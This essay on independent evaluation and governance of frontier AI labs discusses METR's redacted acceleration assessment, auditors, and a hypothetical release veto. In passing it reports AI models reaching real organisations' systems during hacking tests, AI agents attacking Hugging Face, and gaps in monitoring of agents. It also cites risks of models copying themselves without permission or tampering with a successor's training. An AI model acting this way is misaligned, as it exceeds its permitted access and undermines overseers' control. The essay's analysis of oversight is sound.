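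METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates ranging from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the estimate was 1.4.

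METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the index. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

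Anthropic has a decent reason for the redactions, because a technique that speeds up its own research might also speed up research at a company with worse safeguards. But a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell from the redacted pages which motive applied. They can check only the weaker part of METR's case and must take the rest on trust. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader would be useful.

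In a security organisation, the second reader would often be a committee with clearance, such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give Congress a similar role, at least for one report.

The finding went against what at least some of METR's staff expected, which is some reason to trust its judgement here. Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

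### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two and said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

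The public wording was true, and Anthropic could defend it because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would not have guessed from the wording that the estimate was three hundredths below the figure the company said it had not reached.

The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which the company had revised in the same August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that they appeared to have crossed it, though she did not present this as METR's official view.

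Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic thus accepted METR's conclusion but did not fully concede METR's point about July.

This case does fairly well on the four-part test. Anthropic had taken a position, METR disputed it, and Anthropic moved toward METR's view. The fourth part is the problem, because Anthropic had held the underlying data all along and was nine days from selling shares to the public, when a company's lawyers are especially anxious not to understate a risk. METR probably affected the timing, since Anthropic would have found it awkward to keep saying "not yet" the week after an evaluator it had invited said otherwise. Showing that METR influenced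 the models themselves would require a change to a training run or a release.

### The fourth incident

METR's work had one of its clearest effects before METR gave any advice. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

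In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic might never have found the fourth incident if it had not had to organise its files for an outsider. The four-part test doesn't capture this effect, because METR had not objected to anything. The British detainee inquiry had a similar effect, when someone finally counted cases that the agencies had treated as isolated.

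In October 2026, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and the company extended that monitoring in response.

### Whether METR can be a check on a lab

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun doing this with METR. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reported that six METR staff were getting company hardware, desks, and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

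Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff, was too close to the people it reviewed, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

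The complaint about authority is correct, and Amodei's comparison fails on this point because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. The complaint about staff is also fair. If METR's evaluators worked 40-hour weeks, the November assessment took about 1,100 hours, whereas the British committee's staff spent 30,000 hours on detainees.

The criticism that evaluators are too close to the companies they review is harder to judge. In 2026 METR told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, that its monitoring looked weak and that it might have missed its own threshold. A captured reviewer would not usually be so critical. Friendship may still affect reviews in ways that leave no record, for example by making some questions seem rude to ask.

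*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which came out six weeks before the November redactions, raised a different doubt. Cotra thought that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make the sort of standardised claims an auditor could verify. An auditor can confirm that a lab ran its safety test and that the model passed, but whether the test would have caught a dangerous model is a research question. Cotra wants the evidence on such questions made public so that other researchers can debate it.

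### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need people to talk to as well as data. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying they feared that the company's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems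 possible to monitor, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI did not give details of what the three had done.

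Without those details, outsiders can't decide who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control how information leaves the company, and attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. If a researcher sent METR documents outside the agreed channel, a company could punish that and still want an honest review. But "the way he communicated" could also mean that he was too frank in a meeting.

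The effect on other staff depends more on what they think happened than on who is right. Suppose an evaluator asks the engineer who ran last month's tests whether the results surprised her. They did, but if she has just read that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to the same evaluator, she may say that she needs to check with the legal department. The evaluator will record that it interviewed her, and its access will look as good as before.

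Witnesses before Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee have some legal protection against being punished for their evidence. A lab could offer its staff something similar by promising, in its contract with an evaluator, not to discipline them for answering questions on the agreed subject, while keeping its ordinary rules for documents. The promise would have to be public to reassure staff who are considering whether to answer.

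There is little evidence here to apply the four-part test to. The researchers' letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. If OpenAI does admit them, the promise will explain that decision at least as well as the letter does.

### Government testers

A government tester doesn't depend on a lab for its funding or existence, but it may depend on politicians for both. The US Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The department didn't need an act of Congress to create the institute or to change it. The centre therefore began with even less protection than the privacy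 board, whose members had fixed terms they could go to court over.

A tester in that position can lose its independence without anyone dismissing its staff. If White House officials ask for results by telephone, there may be no document for Congress or a journalist to request. If the centre also stops publishing, outsiders can't tell, as with JASON, whether its advice delayed a dangerous model or was ignored, so its influence is unproven on the four-part test.

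Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has said that it plans to assess those transcripts as well. Anthropic might have assessed them anyway, but because it stated the plan publicly, outsiders can now ask for the result.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one of them as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". In December the White House added deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

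The auditors are thus due to arrive a month before the standards. Without a standard to apply, an auditor will tend to check whether the company follows its own procedures, which the company can write to be easy to comply with. The gap may be only a matter of scheduling, though, since new auditors need a few weeks to settle in.

The companies are to hire the auditors, so each will probably choose and pay its own. Financial auditing works this way too, with mixed results. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts for years. Congress still let companies pay their auditors, but it barred auditors from selling them most kinds of consulting, gave independent directors the choice of auditor, and created a body to inspect the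 auditors.

METR avoids the problem by taking no fee. Other evaluators may not be able to, and some have other business with the labs. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Accenture is too large to depend much on Anthropic, but the partnership gives it a reason to want Claude to do well.

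A deadline for hiring auditors also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will see their findings. A listed company must publish its financial auditor's opinion, and investors notice if the opinion is late or qualified. A confidential AI audit could still help a company's directors, who would hear about a problem from somebody other than the managers responsible for it, but the public would learn little more than that an audit had taken place. The four-part test can't be applied to the accord's auditors yet because the first deadline is still weeks away, and it may never be possible to apply it if their reports stay private.

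## Applying these powers to a frontier lab: a worked release decision

A lab that hires an auditor must still decide what happens when the auditor or the lab's own panel thinks a model isn't ready. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company faces when it creates such a panel.

- Its responsibilities might include advising the directors, overseeing releases, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its principles, or hearing from whistleblowers.
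- Its legal structure can be internal, as a group of employees, or external, as a separate body with a contract.
- Its membership depends on who appoints and removes people, what they know and how many hours they can give.
- Its decisions may or may not bind the company.
- Its resources are money, information and outside expertise.

Schuett and his co-authors mention only briefly that a board might be able to veto or delay a release. Later proposals make that power central. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent supervisor inside each lab with the power to stop the lab from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting AI agents work outside a sandbox. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk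 model may go on sale. Neither arrangement existed in April 2026, when *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concluded that nobody outside a frontier lab could force it to change, delay or withdraw a model.

### A test with twelve volunteers

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in three weeks. One danger is that it could help untrained people break into hospital computer systems. The lab gave twelve such people the model and a day to break into a copy of a hospital's network, and none succeeded. In its briefing, the lab tells the panel only that novices "gained no meaningful help".

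The panel is right to doubt this. If one novice in ten could succeed with the model, there would still be about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of seeing no successes in a test of twelve novices. With 60 novices, that chance falls to about 0.2%. But the larger test would take five weeks, which would delay the release by two weeks. The lab expects the model to bring in an extra $30 million a week, so the delay would cost $60 million, or less if customers are willing to wait.

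The panel could have any of four charters, each of which adds a power to the one above it.

| Charter | Who learns that the test had twelve volunteers | Delay the panel can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Perhaps nobody outside the test team | None |
| Guaranteed access | The panel, and anyone it tells inside the lab | None |
| Public reply before release | Customers, competitors and officials | As long as the reply takes to write |
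| Veto for up to four weeks, which directors can override in public | The directors, who must now take a position | Up to four weeks |

### The objection under each charter

If the panel can only advise, it tells the chief executive that it can't judge the claim without the results. She asks the head of testing, who says the test went well, and the model goes on sale on time. She hasn't broken any rule, and she may not know about the twelve volunteers either. If she wanted to avoid the panel's advice, she could schedule its meeting for the week after the release. The members could resign, as most of Axon's did, but it is hard to protest publicly over a test report they have never seen.

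With guaranteed access, the panel reads the report and interviews the engineer who ran the test. It learns the number and that the volunteers used a weaker version of the model from two months earlier. This may be enough to change the chief executive's mind, because the panel can tell her exactly what is wrong and what would fix it. The review takes a few days of staff time, and she can still release the model on schedule without the public learning of the panel's objection.

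A lab can evade an access rule by delivering 4,000 pages on the last Friday, or by interpreting "access" narrowly. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge. A charter that lists each document and its delivery date leaves less to interpret.

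Under the public-reply charter, the panel publishes a short objection, and the lab must accept or reject it, with reasons, before the release. The US energy secretary has 45 days to answer the nuclear safety board, but that would be too long here, because the model would have been on sale for more than three weeks by then. A hospital considering the model can now ask its own statistician whether twelve people are enough. Competitors will also read the objection, and hackers may too, so the panel should describe the test's weakness without explaining how to attack a hospital.

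Writing the reply takes a few days and needn't delay the release. The chief executive may find it easier to run a test on 30 people, which could finish within three weeks. If the true success rate were one in ten, a test of that size would record no successes only about 4% of the time. She could instead publish a general statement about how seriously the lab takes safety, accept the objection and schedule the larger test for the autumn, or call the release a "preview" and offer it to two million people.

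Rosenbacke and colleagues would count a public answer about who controls AI as a non-answer unless it gives a named decision-maker, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). Even the first three requirements would improve the reply in this case, because the lab would have to print the number twelve.

The veto changes what happens if nobody acts. Under the other charters the model goes on sale, perhaps after a reply, but under the veto charter it stays unreleased for up to four weeks past the planned date unless the directors vote to override the panel and publish their names and reasons the same day.

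If the panel objects at once, the 60-person test can start immediately and the release slips by two weeks. If the panel settles for the 30-person test, the release needn't slip. If it waits until the day before the release to object, the veto will expire a week before the larger test is finished, and the lab will have lost up to $120 million without getting an answer. The charter should therefore require the panel to raise any objection within, say, ten days of receiving the evidence. The veto period should also begin only when the evidence arrives, or the lab could use it up by withholding the report.

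The directors would have to understand the dispute quickly, and many may be badly placed to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level oversight of risk at only three of twelve developers. The chief executives of most of the twelve kept a lot of discretion over whether to go ahead.

A veto gives the lab more reason to look for loopholes, since it now has money at stake. It could call the model a minor update, or let a partner company sell it first. The directors could also override every objection by reusing the same paragraph each time. That would be legal under the charter, and it would work as long as customers, investors and staff didn't mind.

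### Where the comparison with state bodies weakens

When the Dutch commission refuses a phone tap, the intelligence service doesn't lose business to a rival. But if a panel delays a model for two weeks, some customers may buy one from a competitor that hasn't tested its model on anyone. The careful lab would then lose revenue without making the hospitals any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only once a set number of labs have signed up, as with some treaties. That is fair to the first lab to sign, but it also lets every lab support the idea while waiting for the others to sign.

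Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, but a lab competing for engineers could plausibly recover part of the $60 million this way. He also wants legislation, which would bind his competitors too.

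Labs also release models quickly. The Dutch commission decides most requests within a week, but requests to tap a phone are much alike, and a new model may need a test that nobody has designed yet. If the hospital test takes five weeks and the lab releases a model every six, the panel will usually be finishing one review as the next begins. Rosenbacke's group calls the backlog "review debt". They want labs to publish how long each model took to build and to check. They also want a rule set in advance for what must be finished before the next step. The published figures would show when checking is falling behind, but the group concedes that a review can take a long time and still be done badly.

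A minister needs parliament's agreement to abolish a statutory veto, but a lab's directors may be able to rewrite their panel's charter in an afternoon, even while an objection is open. A contract with an outside body gives stronger protection, but a court may award money for a breach rather than order the company to hold back a model. Rights attached to special shares are stronger still, although shareholders may be able to vote them away, as with Anthropic's trust. A simple partial remedy is a rule that changes to the charter take effect six months after the lab publishes them and never apply to an open objection. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The charter would be harder to change quietly if the lab wrote it into its published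 safety framework.

Fewer outsiders have a right to read trade secrets than state secrets. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic why it had redacted METR's report on the speed of the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the material was commercially sensitive and that the committee could not have it. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Parliament gave its intelligence committee a statutory right to intelligence files but has created no similar right to AI companies' files. Medicines regulators routinely read drug companies' secrets, so Parliament could create one.

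Even a generous publication right may have a similar exception. Anthropic gave up its veto over the METR staff in its offices, but it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the hospital case, the lab could hardly call the number of volunteers a trade secret, but it might claim that the network it built for the test is one, and then redact the whole page.

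The largest difference may be that an unreleased model can already be in use, for example writing the company's code, whereas a phone tap collects nothing until someone approves it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control arise at this stage, such as a model running copies of itself without permission or tampering with the training of its successor. Outsiders have begun to examine models before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models.

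A release veto still suits the hospital case fairly well, because outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it. For a model that might act against its own developers, the panel would need the power to object earlier, perhaps when agents first work unattended or when more than a hundred employees get access.

### Objections to binding panels

A veto can delay a fix as easily as a launch. Suppose the lab's current model has a flaw that lets users get around its safeguards, and the new model fixes it. Customers would keep using the flawed model while the panel waits for the hospital test. The charter could let the lab release urgent fixes immediately and have the panel rule on them within three days. But labs would be tempted to describe launches as fixes, much as some British authorities marked too many data requests urgent. The lab should never need the panel's permission to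 switch a model off, so it could always withdraw the flawed one, but a veto could still delay the replacement.

Liability is harder to answer. If the directors override the panel and somebody then uses the model to attack a hospital, the panel's written objection will probably be the best evidence against the company, so its lawyers may ask members to put less in writing. Members may also worry about being sued themselves if they approve a model that does harm. The lab can insure them and promise to pay their legal costs, but that doesn't protect the lab, and no charter can guarantee that a court will never see the documents. But the risk of liability also gives directors a reason to read the objection before they override it.

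Frightened members may also refuse too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. The researchers would judge a decision by whether people disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not by how it turned out. This is sensible but will be hard to stick to after a disaster.

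Capture matters more for a binding panel than for an advisory one, since a company gains more from controlling a veto than from controlling advice. Money is part of the problem. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A pooled fund would stop a lab from choosing and paying its own critic, but it would do less about career ties, because many of the people who can judge a frontier model used to work at a lab or hope to. Fixed terms and a waiting period before members can join the lab would help a little.

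A panel may also use its veto only in easy cases. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A panel that expects the directors to override it may approve the hardest case, which makes the launch look safer than if the panel had said nothing. Requiring the panel to publish its reasons for not objecting would make such an approval more embarrassing, though a timid panel could still publish weak reasons.

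The lab's own staff may also assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board, as Schuett and colleagues note. The test team could stop at twelve volunteers, assuming the panel would object if that were too few. The lab can reduce this risk by making the team justify its sample size in writing before the panel sees the results.

A lab can't answer an objection about who writes the charter by redrafting it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A lab that chooses its panel's members and defines what counts as a release is still policing itself, even if the panel has a veto. Giving the decision to a regulator would meet this objection. The regulator could demand more tests, safeguards or training, but it would still need staff who thought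 to ask how many volunteers there were.
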